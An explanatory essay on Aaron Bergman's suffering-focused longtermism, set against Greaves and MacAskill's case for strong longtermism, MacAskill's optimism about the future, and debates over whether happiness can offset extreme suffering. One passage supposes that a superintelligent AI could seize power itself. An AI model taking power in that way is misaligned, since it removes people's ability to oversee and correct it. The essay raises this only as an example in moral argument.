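# Aaron Bergman on longtermism and the value of the long-term future

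## Bergman's starting point: a longtermist who gives suffering extra weight

Aaron Bergman is a writer and podcaster in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. He graduated from Georgetown University in December 2021 with degrees in economics and mathematics, and founded the university's effective altruism group as a student. He writes Aaron's Blog, posts often on the Effective Altruism Forum (the movement's main discussion site) and hosts the podcast *Pigeon Hour*.

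Bergman accepts longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly. But he doubts that a long future would be good. Many longtermists expect it to be, and so make human survival a top priority. Bergman also thinks that some suffering is so severe that no amount of happiness could outweigh it. He discusses longtermism mostly in short forum posts, comments and recorded conversations.

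### The argument from scale

Bergman starts from the argument that the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They defend strong longtermism, the view that far-future effects matter most, where "the far future" means everything from about a hundred years onwards. Their thesis covers only the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or what career a graduate picks. They claim that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

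The argument begins with an estimate of the number of future people. Mammal species last between half a million and 6 million years on average. If humanity lasts a million years with 10 billion lives per century, then 10¹⁴ people (a hundred trillion) are still to come. In this cautious scenario, nobody leaves Earth and no computer is ever conscious. Settling the Solar System raises the figure to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way raises it to 10³⁶.

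Nobody knows which scenario will happen, so Greaves and MacAskill use the expected number of future lives, which they get by multiplying the number in each scenario by its probability and adding the results. Very large scenarios dominate this sum. If you start from the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴, adding a 50% chance that no future people will exist halves the expected number, while adding a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises it about a hundredfold. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, but they also test the argument with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and the cautious 10¹⁴, for readers who distrust scenarios on the scale of galaxies.

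The next step concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The effects of any attempt to help people in a million years may fade long before then. Extinction is the clearest exception because it is permanent, while a species that survives its dangerous periods may last a very long time. A small change in the odds of extinction now therefore affects everyone who might come later. On the cautious estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) does as much good as saving a million lives. On the main estimate, it does as much good as saving ten quadrillion.

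Greaves and MacAskill compare this with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their figures for what the same $100 buys elsewhere, counted in lives or the equivalent, are these:

| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's past survey of large asteroids | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
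| Finding the remaining very large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems that can stop pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Safety and policy work on advanced AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The case is shaky on the cautious estimate, where AI work is the only spending still open to a donor that beats bednets. The AI figure is also the least certain in the table. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. They assume that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On the two larger estimates, nearly everything in the table beats bednets by a wide margin, and only a large change to the inputs would reverse the result.

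### What happens if the average life is bad

The calculation for extinction treats each future life as a good thing to add, an input that a reader can reverse with a small change. Greaves and MacAskill explicitly assume that people on average have lives of "significantly positive welfare".

In a simple example, each life gets a score, where zero means the life is no better or worse than never existing. If 90% of future people have lives that score +10 and the other 10% have terrible lives that score −80, the average is 9 − 8 = +1. With 10¹⁴ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ adds a million lives in expectation, for a value of +1 million. If the terrible lives instead score −100, the average is 9 − 10 = −1, and the same reduction in risk has a value of −1 million. Using the main estimate of 10²⁴ lives multiplies either value by ten billion without changing its sign.

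(These scores are invented. The point is only that the size of the future tells you how much is at stake in survival, and you need a separate argument to tell you whether survival is good.)

Greaves and MacAskill accept that if the continuation of civilization would be bad in expectation, reducing the risk of extinction is no longer good. But they point out that some choices affect how a long future goes without affecting whether there is one. Their example is a superintelligent AI, one that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. It could take power itself, or a dictator could use it to make a regime permanent. A large population may exist for a very long time whether or not this happens. Raising the average score across that population from −3 to −2 is worth as much as raising it from +2 to +3, so a person can be very pessimistic about the future and still be a strong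 longtermist.

This answer shifts attention from the length of the future to its quality, and other longtermists have since made the same shift for their own reasons. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that reducing existential risk should not be the sole priority, because many actions can influence the long-term future in other ways. According to the paper, focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures came in just two kinds, one far more valuable than the other.

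A pessimist has particular reason to worry about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, such as a galaxy full of miserable digital minds. Reducing extinction risk can increase s-risks, because a civilization that survives and spreads could produce such suffering, while a disaster that ended all sentient life would rule it out.

### Adding up happiness and suffering

The scores in the example are based on total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. Greaves and MacAskill adopt it for their calculations and later argue that much of their case holds without it. Adding scores this way allows offsetting, which means making an outcome good overall by adding enough happiness to outweigh the suffering in it. In the example, nine people at +10 more than offset each terrible life at −80.

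Offsetting has consequences that many people find hard to accept. The best known is the Repugnant Conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains by comparing two populations. Everyone in A has a very good life and everyone in Z has a life barely worth living, but Z counts as better because it has so many more people. *The Very Repugnant Conclusion*, a post on LessWrong, describes a harsher version, in which a world of very happy people is worse than a world with a larger number of suffering people, so long as the second also contains enough lives barely worth living. For instance, a million people at +100 have less total welfare than ten million people at −100 together with 200 billion people at +0.01.

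Bergman and Max Alexander debated this case in *#13 Aaron Bergman and Max Alexander debate the Very Repugnant Conclusion*, a podcast episode hosted by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse. Anyone who thinks that no amount of happiness can offset the worst suffering can resist the conclusion, at least where the suffering is severe enough. One such view gives preventing extreme suffering lexical priority over happiness. This means you compare two worlds by their extreme suffering and consider happiness only to break a tie.

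### The list of July 2023

Bergman's most compact statement of his own values is a reply he wrote on July 11, 2023, to a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was running a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions, about where he should donate "under my values", and the reader asked what those values were. The reply is in *Aaron Bergman's Quick takes*, a running page of his short posts.

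Bergman put "some flavor of hedonic utilitarianism" at the top, a view on which wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. He said he endorsed moral uncertainty in principle but was "pretty convinced" of this view. Further down he made the hedonic part explicit, saying that nothing has value in itself except how good or bad experiences feel. This rules out the idea, which some people hold, that the survival of humanity, or of its art and science, has value beyond what anyone feels. For Bergman, survival is good only if the experiences that follow from it are good on balance.

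He also wrote that longtermism "as explicitly defined" is true, and added that he didn't necessarily endorse the cluster of beliefs that tends to come with it. He didn't say which beliefs he meant, but the distinction fits Greaves and MacAskill's definition well. Neither clause of their thesis includes the claim that the future will be good, or that preventing extinction is the best way to help it, so a person can accept the definition and reject those claims.

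Bergman's list also includes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks about them. He credited the arguments that the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette had made on the 80,000 Hours podcast, but he thought it doesn't much matter whether realism is true once you have settled what is good and bad.

Bergman called himself a "suffering focused total utilitarian", a label he described as "the annoying phrase I made up for myself". He agrees with the standard case for longtermism on the "total utilitarian" half. He counts experiences equally, whoever has them and whenever they occur. He thinks the value of an outcome comes from adding up those experiences, and he accepts that this makes the far future enormously important.

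The "suffering focused" half covers two separate complaints. One is that many total utilitarians, perhaps most, give suffering too little weight. Bergman said he didn't think it mattered whether their mistake was empirical or moral, and the example above shows why. If you move the terrible lives from −80 to −100, the average comes out at −1 whether you did so because you learned that they hurt more than you had supposed or because you decided that the same pain should count for more.

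He called his other complaint perhaps his most substantive departure from the usual view. He held that happiness and suffering can share one moral scale and that we can trade one against the other, but that some instances of suffering could not be offset by any amount of wellbeing. This is a stronger claim than the complaint about weight, since more happiness can always make up for a heavier weight on suffering. His 2025 essay makes the full argument.

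### How much extra weight

He had already encountered the difference between the two complaints in October 2022, when he criticized how MacAskill handles moral uncertainty. MacAskill had suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that someone split 50/50 between classical utilitarianism and strict negative utilitarianism (on which only suffering counts) should end up giving suffering twice its usual weight. The classical view gives happiness and suffering a weight of 1 each, while the negative view gives happiness 0 and suffering 1. Averaging the two gives happiness 0.5 and suffering 1.

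Even this mild correction can change the answer. In the original example, with the terrible lives at −80, it changes the balance from 1 (9 minus 8) to −7 (9 minus 16).

Bergman objected that the averaging is less neutral than it looks, because weighing the two views and adding the results is already how a total utilitarian thinks. He imagined a suffering-focused twin of MacAskill who also starts at 50/50 but reasons the other way. The twin concludes that happiness now deserves twice the weight, but that severe enough suffering outweighs any amount of happiness, so the doubling changes nothing. Bergman instead proposed imagining the two views bargaining over what to do in the real world. He expected some share of a person's resources would then go to projects a negative utilitarian would choose. He suggested exactly half as a possible share, but said he hadn't thought about it enough to claim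 that outright.

The objection seems right about lexical views. No finite weight captures a view on which some suffering outweighs all happiness, so a weighted average must either misdescribe that view or let it override the others every time. The objection is less decisive against the plain negative utilitarianism that MacAskill had in mind, since that view uses ordinary weights, and an average of the two is at least a possible compromise.

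None of this establishes whether the actual future will be net-positive or net-negative. Bergman's doubts are partly about the present. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he mentioned in passing that he thinks the current world is net-negative. He also differs from the standard case for longtermism partly because of who gets counted. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of future lives cover humans and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including digital ones. A hedonic utilitarian has to count every creature that can feel pain, and Bergman had wild animals in mind when he disputed MacAskill's optimism about the future in May 2023.

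## The reply to MacAskill: will the future be good on balance?

In chapter 9 of his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that the future will probably be good. He starts from what people want. They spend their time and money on things they like, for themselves, their families and sometimes strangers, so good outcomes need little explanation. For example, people buy ice cream because they like it. Bad outcomes are mostly side effects, like the pain a patient puts up with during an operation in order to be healthy. Some people do want others to suffer, but they are rare.

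MacAskill compares eutopia, the best possible future, with anti-eutopia, the worst. He thinks anti-eutopia would be worse than eutopia would be good, but also much less likely. He argues that a rich civilization could get close to eutopia because its members keep pursuing what they want and some of them also want to help others. Any explanation of how a civilization could put most of its resources into misery would probably be convoluted. In *Trish's Shortform*, forum user Trish summarized the same argument from a podcast interview with MacAskill: some altruists will systematically pursue good things, but very few sadists will systematically pursue bad ones.

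### The missing middle

Bergman replied on May 10, 2023. He recorded his objection, had an AI tool turn the recording into prose, and edited the result until he endorsed all of it. He accepted most of MacAskill's argument, including the claim that anti-eutopia is unlikely. But he objected that MacAskill looks only at the two ends of a range of possible futures, ordered by how much of their resources people devote to creating happiness or misery. In the middle of that range, "you just have the universe doing its thing," and nobody is aiming at either.

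Most of what happens there has no moral value, because rocks and stars feel nothing. The only exception we know of is evolution, which, without anyone intending it, produces animals that can suffer. Bergman thinks these animals suffer more than they enjoy. An animal that is killed instantly loses all its future offspring, but nothing improves its reproductive prospects nearly as fast. Even mating raises its reproductive success only a little. If feelings track how much is at stake for reproduction, the worst pains should be stronger than the best pleasures. Bergman noted that MacAskill makes this point elsewhere in the book.

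He said it was "definitely true" that animals probably feel more pain than happiness over their lives. If the only choice were between no wild animals and wild animals living as they do now, he thought it would be overwhelmingly important that they not exist.

This argument alone doesn't seem to me to justify that confidence, because it concerns how intense animals' feelings are, not how often they have them. Suppose an animal eats 300 meals worth +1 each and then dies a death worth −200. Its life totals +100. If the death is worth −400, the total is −100. In both cases, death hurts far more than a meal pleases. Pain also helps an animal reproduce only if it changes what the animal does, so natural selection wouldn't necessarily make the pain of dying proportional to what the animal loses by dying. On the other hand, many species produce thousands of young, nearly all of which die within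 days, so they have very few meals to offset their deaths.

MacAskill was less sure than Bergman. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, he said he didn't know whether wild animals' lives are good or bad. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, asked whether people should then spend their time destroying nature. MacAskill called that "a possible implication" but thought it very unlikely to be the best thing people could do.

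### How bad the middle has to be

An example with invented numbers shows when the middle would change the answer. Suppose eutopia has a 10% chance and a score of +100, while anti-eutopia has a 0.1% chance and a score of −1,000. Eutopia then adds 10 to the expected value of the future and anti-eutopia subtracts 1, for a total of +9. The middle has the remaining 89.9% of the probability.

| Average score in the middle | Expected value of the future |
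|---|---|
| 0 | +9 |
| −5 | +4.5 |
| −10 | about 0 |
| −20 | −9 |

MacAskill's comparison of extremes gives the right answer if the middle averages zero or better. Below about −10, it gives the wrong one.

A score of −10 means the middle is a tenth as bad as eutopia is good, which is worse than it may look. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly co-written with his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) writes that on views such as total utilitarianism, the best futures use almost everything in some 20 billion reachable galaxies in the most valuable way possible. The essays suggest that the vast majority of other uses have essentially no value. A few planets of struggling animals would count for very little on that scale. For the middle to average −10, a great deal of suffering would have to spread through space along with civilization.

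### Would settlers bring wild animals?

Planets without life have zero value, however many there are. Wild animals on Earth would go on living if humans died out, so their suffering counts against human survival only if humans add to it. Bergman's objection therefore depends heavily on what happens when people expand into space.

Bergman expected expansion to bring more wild suffering along with more deliberate activity. He wrote that this unplanned suffering "seems more likely to complement agentic resource deployment" than to substitute for it. He reasoned that an expanding civilization must spread concentrated energy, and will probably spread other things that life can use, such as water, DNA and computation.

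In a podcast debate with Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, Bergman imagined someone creating a copy of Earth with nothing especially dystopian about it. Filan asked whether it would contain too much suffering for its pleasures to outweigh. "Not necessarily," Bergman said, but he leaned toward yes if wild animals were included. He was much more committed to the general claim that some amount of suffering is too much to outweigh than to this judgment about Earth.

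The second Earth shows what is at stake if settlers copy whole ecosystems, which they may not do. So far, people have often replaced forests and grasslands with farms and cities. MacAskill concludes in the same chapter of his book that if wild animals have lives worse than nothing, human expansion has been good for them overall because it has reduced their numbers.

Energy and water don't produce animals by themselves either. On Earth, the first animals appeared about three billion years after the first life. Settlers who wanted animals sooner, perhaps because they like forests or want to make a planet livable, would have to bring them. Digital settlers might need no ecosystems, though they could run simulations in which creatures evolve and suffer. Bergman mentions computation, which could include such simulations. His claim about expansion could be true, but he gives little evidence that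 it is likely.

*Better Futures* contains a better example of a bad middle. It estimates that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and says that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. People want cheap meat, and the suffering is a side effect that hardly anyone wants, as MacAskill's account of motives would predict. So Bergman could grant that bad outcomes are mostly side effects and still deny that they are small. A future civilization might treat digital minds the way people now treat software, with similar results on a larger scale. These cases also fall between the two extremes, though they differ from the unsteered nature that Bergman had in mind.

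One reader, Puggy Knudson, replied to Bergman's post that recent history suggests things are getting better faster, and that this justifies MacAskill's optimism. This is a fair point about human lives, but it is much weaker if you count farmed animals, because factory farming grew over the same period.

Bergman said that including the middle makes things "look significantly worse", but he did not say that the total is negative. He also conceded that MacAskill had written nothing formally incorrect. When he reread the chapter to draft his reply, he noticed a sentence where MacAskill claimed only that comparing the two extremes lets us "make some progress". He still thought a typical reader would come away believing that the comparison settles more than it does.

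### How much suffering should count

The expected value also depends on how you weigh suffering against happiness. In October 2022, Bergman objected that MacAskill's doubling of the weight of suffering isn't neutral and argued for a bargain between the two views instead.

*Better Futures* defends the step he found arbitrary. Averaging two moral views requires a common unit, and doubling follows if both views agree on how bad suffering is. A view on which happiness counts only up to some limit, while suffering counts without limit, agrees with classical utilitarianism whenever you choose between two amounts of suffering. Lowering the limit on happiness brings this view closer to negative utilitarianism without changing how bad suffering is, so the badness of suffering is a reasonable common unit.

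But it isn't the only possible unit. You could assume instead that the views agree on how much better the best future is than extinction, or adjust their scores so that each view's scores vary equally across possible outcomes. The essays test these methods on someone who divides their belief evenly between three kinds of utilitarianism, which differ in whether they put limits on total value. This person must choose between two options:

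| | Near-best future | Pleasant future limited to the Solar System | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Riskier option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If the views assign the same value to the gap between extinction and the best future, the riskier option comes out far worse than extinction. If their variation is equalized instead, the options nearly tie, with the safer one slightly ahead. Comparing the views in pairs, as in the argument about lowering the limit on happiness, strongly favors the riskier option. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such comparisons "very thorny" and don't argue for a strong conclusion. I think this supports Bergman's complaint that the arithmetic isn't neutral, though it doesn't show that bargaining would do better. Bargaining also needs a starting point, such as how much of a person's money each view controls.

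MacAskill's own figure has moved toward Bergman's view. In a note to the essays, he reports draft work that weights suffering at around four to ten times happiness. In the invented example, a weight of four makes anti-eutopia subtract 4 instead of 1, and a weight of ten makes it subtract 10. At ten, anti-eutopia cancels out eutopia, so any negative average in the middle makes the whole future negative.

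MacAskill still suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks. He expects people to miss chances to create something good more often than they create suffering, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. He says he is far from certain.

### Measuring a future against the best one

*Better Futures* is mostly about futures between the extremes. Its main claim is that humanity will probably survive this century but is likely to have a far worse future than it could have had. One of the essays, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, says that in *What We Owe the Future* MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1% of its potential. He later raised this to between 5% and 10%.

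These percentages come from a scale on which extinction scores 0% and the "best feasible future" scores 100%. A future scores 10%, for example, if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

MacAskill uses this scale to compare preventing extinction with improving the futures in which humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average future after survival scores 10%. Raising the chance of survival to 100% adds 20% × 10%, or 2 percentage points of the best feasible future's value. Raising the quality of surviving futures to 100% instead adds 80% × 90%, or 72 points, which is 36 times as much. If survival is 95% likely and the average future scores 5%, improving quality adds 361 times as much. MacAskill concedes that improving futures may be harder than preventing extinction, and treats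 the two as roughly comparable priorities.

Bergman questioned the measure in a short post in 2026, apparently soon after MacAskill discussed it in 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill on how we survive the 'intelligence explosion,' AI character*, released on April 22. Bergman imagined a survey a hundred years from now that finds the world to be 50% as good as the best possible alternative. Then someone discovers that there had been a chance, one in a number with a million zeros, of an outcome five times better than the supposed best. The world's score falls to 10%, even though nobody's life has changed and the expected value of the future, judged from the start, is almost the same.

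He wasn't sure the problem mattered. He called it perhaps a "vibes issue", because a drop from 50% to 10% sounds like a large loss but might reflect only a new comparison. A comment under his post suggested using the 99.9th percentile of possible outcomes instead of the maximum.

The essays had already done something similar by defining the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, meaning a future that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. An outcome as unlikely as the one in Bergman's example doesn't change that benchmark. The essays also calculate the percentile from the standpoint of someone much better informed than we are, so that the benchmark doesn't move each time people change their minds. Bergman's example works against MacAskill's looser wording in the interview, "a future that we could have", but not against this definition.

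A weaker version of the problem remains. Suppose the benchmark is worth 100 and the world is worth 50, and we then learn that outcomes worth 500 had a 0.02% chance. These outcomes fill the top 0.01% of possibilities, so the benchmark rises to 500. The world's score drops from 50% to 10%, but the expected value of the future rises by only about 0.1.

This matters for MacAskill's comparison between survival and quality. With an 80% chance of survival, the drop from 50% to 10% raises the ratio from 4 to 36, although the prospects for any realistic project have barely changed. The ratio measures the gain from a complete success that nobody expects. To choose between projects, you need to know how much good each would do.

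Moorhouse acknowledged a related problem in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, where he said that scoring futures as fractions of the best one has a "missing mood". It makes a future with about a hundred-thousandth of the best one's value sound barren, and he thought it would be a mistake to see such a future that way.

Bergman's own example assumed a world with positive value, although he did not see the present world that way. He considered this inconvenient for the model but not a basic flaw. The scale can handle negative scores. If survival is 80% likely and the average surviving future scores −10%, guaranteeing survival makes the expected outcome 2 points worse. Raising the average to zero instead makes it 8 points better.

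## The 2025 essay: can happiness always make up for suffering?

Bergman first argued that total utilitarianism doesn't require the view that happiness can always offset suffering in 2022, in his part of a longer red-teaming post (one that deliberately looks for faults in a position). He defended the idea about a year later in his debate with Filan, then developed it fully in a forum essay in autumn 2025. He was still correcting the essay on October 7.

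Bergman's logical claim is that you can accept every premise of total utilitarianism and still deny that enough happiness can always make up for suffering. His substantive claim, which he calls metaphysical, is that some suffering is non-offsettable, meaning that no amount of happiness could outweigh it.

### What the premises leave open

Bergman reduces total utilitarianism to five premises, which he calls the Utilitarian Core:

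- Consequentialism: whether an act is right depends on its consequences.
- Hedonic welfarism: only the pleasure and pain of sentient beings matters in itself.
- Impartiality: wellbeing counts the same whoever has it.
- Aggregation: the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it.
- Maximization: the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing in total.

None of these specifies what kind of quantity wellbeing is. Utilitarians usually assume that it behaves like the real numbers, so a day at the beach might score 15 and a paper cut −2. If it does, enough happiness can always offset suffering. For example, if a week of torture scores −2 billion, slightly more than 2 billion pleasures worth +1 each outweigh it.

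Bergman uses a counterexample to show that the five premises don't imply this assumption. He describes each world by a pair (S, H), where S counts instances of catastrophic suffering and H measures all other pleasure and pain. Two groups of people are combined by adding each part separately, so (1, 5) and (0, 20) make (1, 25). When two worlds are compared, S has lexical priority and H only breaks ties. An empty world at (0, 0) therefore ranks above a world at (1, 10¹⁰⁰), which has one instance of catastrophic suffering and more happiness than the universe could hold. This method treats everyone alike, adds up their welfare and ranks any two worlds, but it doesn't let any amount of happiness offset catastrophic suffering.

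The example depends on what "sum" means. Bergman allows any way of combining welfare that treats people alike and counts an improvement for one person as an improvement overall. One commenter replied that the ability to offset any bad with enough good is close to the definition of utilitarianism, and that Bergman should call his view something else. Bergman could drop the word "utilitarianism" and keep his point, because anyone who builds real numbers into the definition still needs to argue that pain and pleasure behave like real numbers.

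Some people think a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplies that argument. It shows that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms chooses as if they were maximizing the expected value of a real-numbered score. Three of the axioms require that the person can rank any two options, that their rankings never go in a circle, and that adding the same chance of the same outcome to both options doesn't change which they prefer.

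Bergman rejects the remaining axiom, continuity. Suppose bliss is better than an ordinary life, and an ordinary life is better than torture. Continuity requires some gamble between bliss and torture, perhaps with a one-in-a-billion chance of torture, that is exactly as good as the ordinary life. Bergman thinks no such gamble exists if the torture is bad enough, so the theorem doesn't apply to him. He also corrects a mistake he made about the theorem in an earlier exchange with the blogger Matthew Adelstein. He adds that nobody could exploit a person with his preferences through a series of losing trades, because the preferences are complete and never circular.

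### Seventy years of torture

To support the substantive claim, Bergman imagines an idealized hedonic egoist who is perfectly rational, knows exactly what every experience would feel like, and cares only about its own pleasure and pain. It will also live every life in the outcome it picks, so whatever is best for it is what a total utilitarian should consider best overall. Someone offers it any amount of happiness, lasting until the end of the universe, in return for first enduring 70 years of the worst conceivable torture. Bergman would refuse, and he doesn't think perfect rationality would change his mind. He thinks that if he took the deal, he would look back on it as "a terrible mistake".

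Because Bergman's chooser lives every life itself, its refusal can't be explained by an objection to using one person for the benefit of others. That objection could explain a similar reaction to Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. Many readers sympathize with the citizens who leave, but the philosopher Mogensen (2022) points out in *The weight of suffering* that they may simply think it wrong to use a child this way. His own reaction changes when he imagines the child in a distant country, with the city's happiness no longer built on her suffering.

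Bergman calls the thought experiment an intuition pump and says it proves nothing. He would be largely satisfied if a reader accepted the rest of his reasoning and sincerely said they would take the deal. One commenter said they would take it "in a heartbeat". Another commenter, Bergman's friend Bruce, thought the idealized chooser should accept.

Bruce also raised a problem for people who would refuse the deal. If it looks equally bad to them whether the reward is 10¹⁰ years of bliss, 10¹⁰⁰ years, or a number of years with ten billion digits, then their reluctance doesn't depend on the size of the reward. They would probably feel just as reluctant if 10²⁰⁰ years were enough to make up for the suffering. Their refusal is therefore good evidence that it would take a huge amount of bliss to make up for the suffering, but only weak evidence that no amount could.

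The essay supports the intuition with testimony from people who have cluster headaches, which cause extreme pain around one eye, or akathisia, an agonizing restlessness. Some of them consider suicide. Bergman argues that philosophers usually think about such pain while comfortable, and that even people who have been through it can't recreate the feeling from memory. This is a good reason to think that most people underrate the worst suffering, but a weaker reason to think that no happiness could make up for it, since someone in agony may be just as unable to imagine extreme bliss.

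Evolution might also explain the intuition. An animal can lose its reproductive prospects faster than it can gain them, an asymmetry Bergman had used against MacAskill in 2023. This could have given us a horror of agony whether or not that horror reflects a moral truth. Bergman grants that this objection has some force, but replies that feelings with an evolutionary origin can still be accurate. If he was right in 2023 that the asymmetry makes the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, then evolution made agony worse to feel as well as more frightening to think about, and the horror is at least partly justified.

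### The compensation schedule

If happiness can make up for a paper cut but not for torture, there must be a threshold between them, and a sudden cutoff looks arbitrary. Bergman responds with the compensation schedule, a function that gives the amount of happiness needed to offset each intensity of suffering. He measures intensity by some physical stand-in, such as the number of neurons signalling pain, which only has to rise whenever the suffering does. As the intensity approaches the threshold, the happiness required grows without limit.

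He doesn't commit himself to a formula, but x/(5 − x) has the right shape:

| Intensity of suffering (x) | Happiness needed to offset it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 4.9 | 49 |
| 4.999 | 4,999 |
| 5 | no finite amount |

Bergman thinks the radical part of his view lies just below the threshold, where offsetting one person's pain could take a number of happy lives too large to write down. He says the step from there to infinity is small. The universe can also hold only so much happiness. If the limit were 49 units, there could never be enough happiness to offset suffering above 4.9, even though the amount needed stays finite up to 5.

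He had also written that some threshold becomes inevitable once the required happiness grows without bound. A commenter, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that this doesn't follow, because the function x² also grows without bound but has a finite value at every intensity, such as 25 at x = 5. Bergman called this a "straightforward error". The schedule therefore only describes what a threshold would look like, and the reason for believing in one has to come from elsewhere, mainly the torture case. When Bruce asked why anyone should accept the schedule, Bergman said it seemed the most natural way to connect accepting paper cuts for the sake of pleasure with refusing the torture.

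He also didn't know where the threshold is. In the Filan debate, he guessed that enough pleasure could offset the suffering caused by the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but was roughly 70% confident that no amount could offset the suffering caused by factory farming.

### One hour against two trillion lives

The schedule makes the price of suffering rise smoothly when you pay in happiness. It does nothing to smooth comparisons between one kind of suffering and another, as Bruce showed with this choice:

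| | Torture above the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 70 years | A trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives |
| Option B | 70 years minus one hour | A trillion human lives and a trillion pig lives, all suffering just below the threshold |

Bergman's view seems to favor creating two trillion miserable lives to avoid one hour of torture. Bruce found this at least as hard to accept as the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

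Bergman at first gave three tentative answers. In one, he said he felt much surer about trades between suffering and happiness than about trades between kinds of suffering, so some version of his view might imply choosing A. In another, he said he would endorse A if the idealized chooser did.

Neither answer can rescue the view. If A is better, it is still better after removing the torture that both options share. That leaves an hour of torture plus two trillion happy lives on A's side, and two trillion lives just below the threshold on the other. Adding the same extra happiness to both sides, enough to offset those miserable lives completely, makes the other side exactly as good as an empty world. A's side is still better, so an hour of torture with a lot of happiness is better than an empty world. But then happiness has made up for the hour of torture, which Bergman says is impossible.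 To choose A, he would have to give up the threshold or one of the basic rules about ranking outcomes.

His remaining answer was that B might be correct, because suffering just below the threshold may feel radically different from suffering above it. He made the same reply to Max Alexander's *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*. Alexander imagines a mugger who threatens to inflict extreme suffering on one person unless you inflict slightly milder suffering on a million others. On the lexical view, you would have to agree however far the mugger raised the number. Alexander says this means preferring worlds with more total suffering. Bergman replied that this begs the question, because the dispute is about which world contains more suffering.

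Alexander also considers letting milder suffering add up until it crosses the threshold. This stops the mugger but creates a different problem. If the world's total is already just short of the threshold, preventing one person from stepping on a Lego brick matters more than giving great joy to billions. Whether a small pain is worth an ice cream could depend on whether someone broke a leg 10,000 years ago.

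### Small steps

Bergman's remaining answer requires a large jump in how suffering feels at the threshold. A forum user called EJT objected by comparing the worst suffering that happiness can offset with the mildest suffering that it can't. The difference between them could be tiny, yet Bergman's view implies that we should refuse that increase even if accepting it would make an enormous happy population a million times better off.

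Heating a bath from 37°C to 100°C in steps of a hundredth of a degree takes 6,300 steps, and if the threshold lies in that range, one of them crosses it. Bergman offered Alexander an analogy for how you might never cross the threshold. If you start at 1 and subtract 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on, you never reach 0.2. But this works only because the steps keep shrinking, whereas the steps in the bath are all the same size and so reach 100°C.

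He can still say that one of the 6,300 steps feels drastically worse than the one before. Bruce doubted this, even for heat, which at first seems a promising example. Water at 35°C is comfortable for a long time and becomes hard to bear somewhere above 40°C. Bruce explained this by saying that pain receptors for heat start to respond at around that temperature, and that more of them fire as the water gets hotter. The pain signals may therefore increase steadily rather than jump.

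EJT had another argument that works even if the feeling does jump. It starts with the suffering that happiness can just offset, and replaces it with a one-in-a-million chance of the slightly worse kind while making everyone else's life much better. This looks like an improvement. After a million such steps, the worse suffering is certain and everyone else is vastly better off. If every step was an improvement, the final result is better than the starting point, so happiness has made up for the worse suffering. To avoid this conclusion, Bergman has to deny that at least one of the steps is an improvement, however small the added risk.

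### Tiny probabilities and short moments

The essay holds that any reduction in the chance of non-offsettable suffering, however small, takes priority over everything else. Bergman reached this view only after trying to talk himself out of it. In the debate with Filan, he said he would turn down great happiness if it came with a 1% risk of living a factory-farmed animal's life, but he was torn at one in a million. At one in 100 trillion, his first reaction was that it was "just not going to happen". Filan thought people should trust their judgment about gambles because they take them all the time, such as by going to the beach despite the risk of sharks.

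Bergman considers a gamble that gives one person a blissful life along with a one-in-ten-billion chance of lifelong torture. If the gamble is worth taking once, he argues, it should still be worth taking when ten billion people take it, and the expected result is then ten billion blissful lives and one life of torture. He rejects that outcome, so he rejects the single gamble too. His position is consistent, but his case against tiny risks depends entirely on the claim that happiness can't offset torture. Someone who finds the single gamble obviously acceptable can use the same reasoning to conclude that the larger outcome is acceptable too.

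EJT asked what this implies for someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. The person would first have to work out which flavor leads to less extreme suffering in expectation, and could consider taste only if the two were exactly equal, which in practice they almost never would be. In Bergman's pairs, H only breaks ties, so happiness would hardly ever affect a decision.

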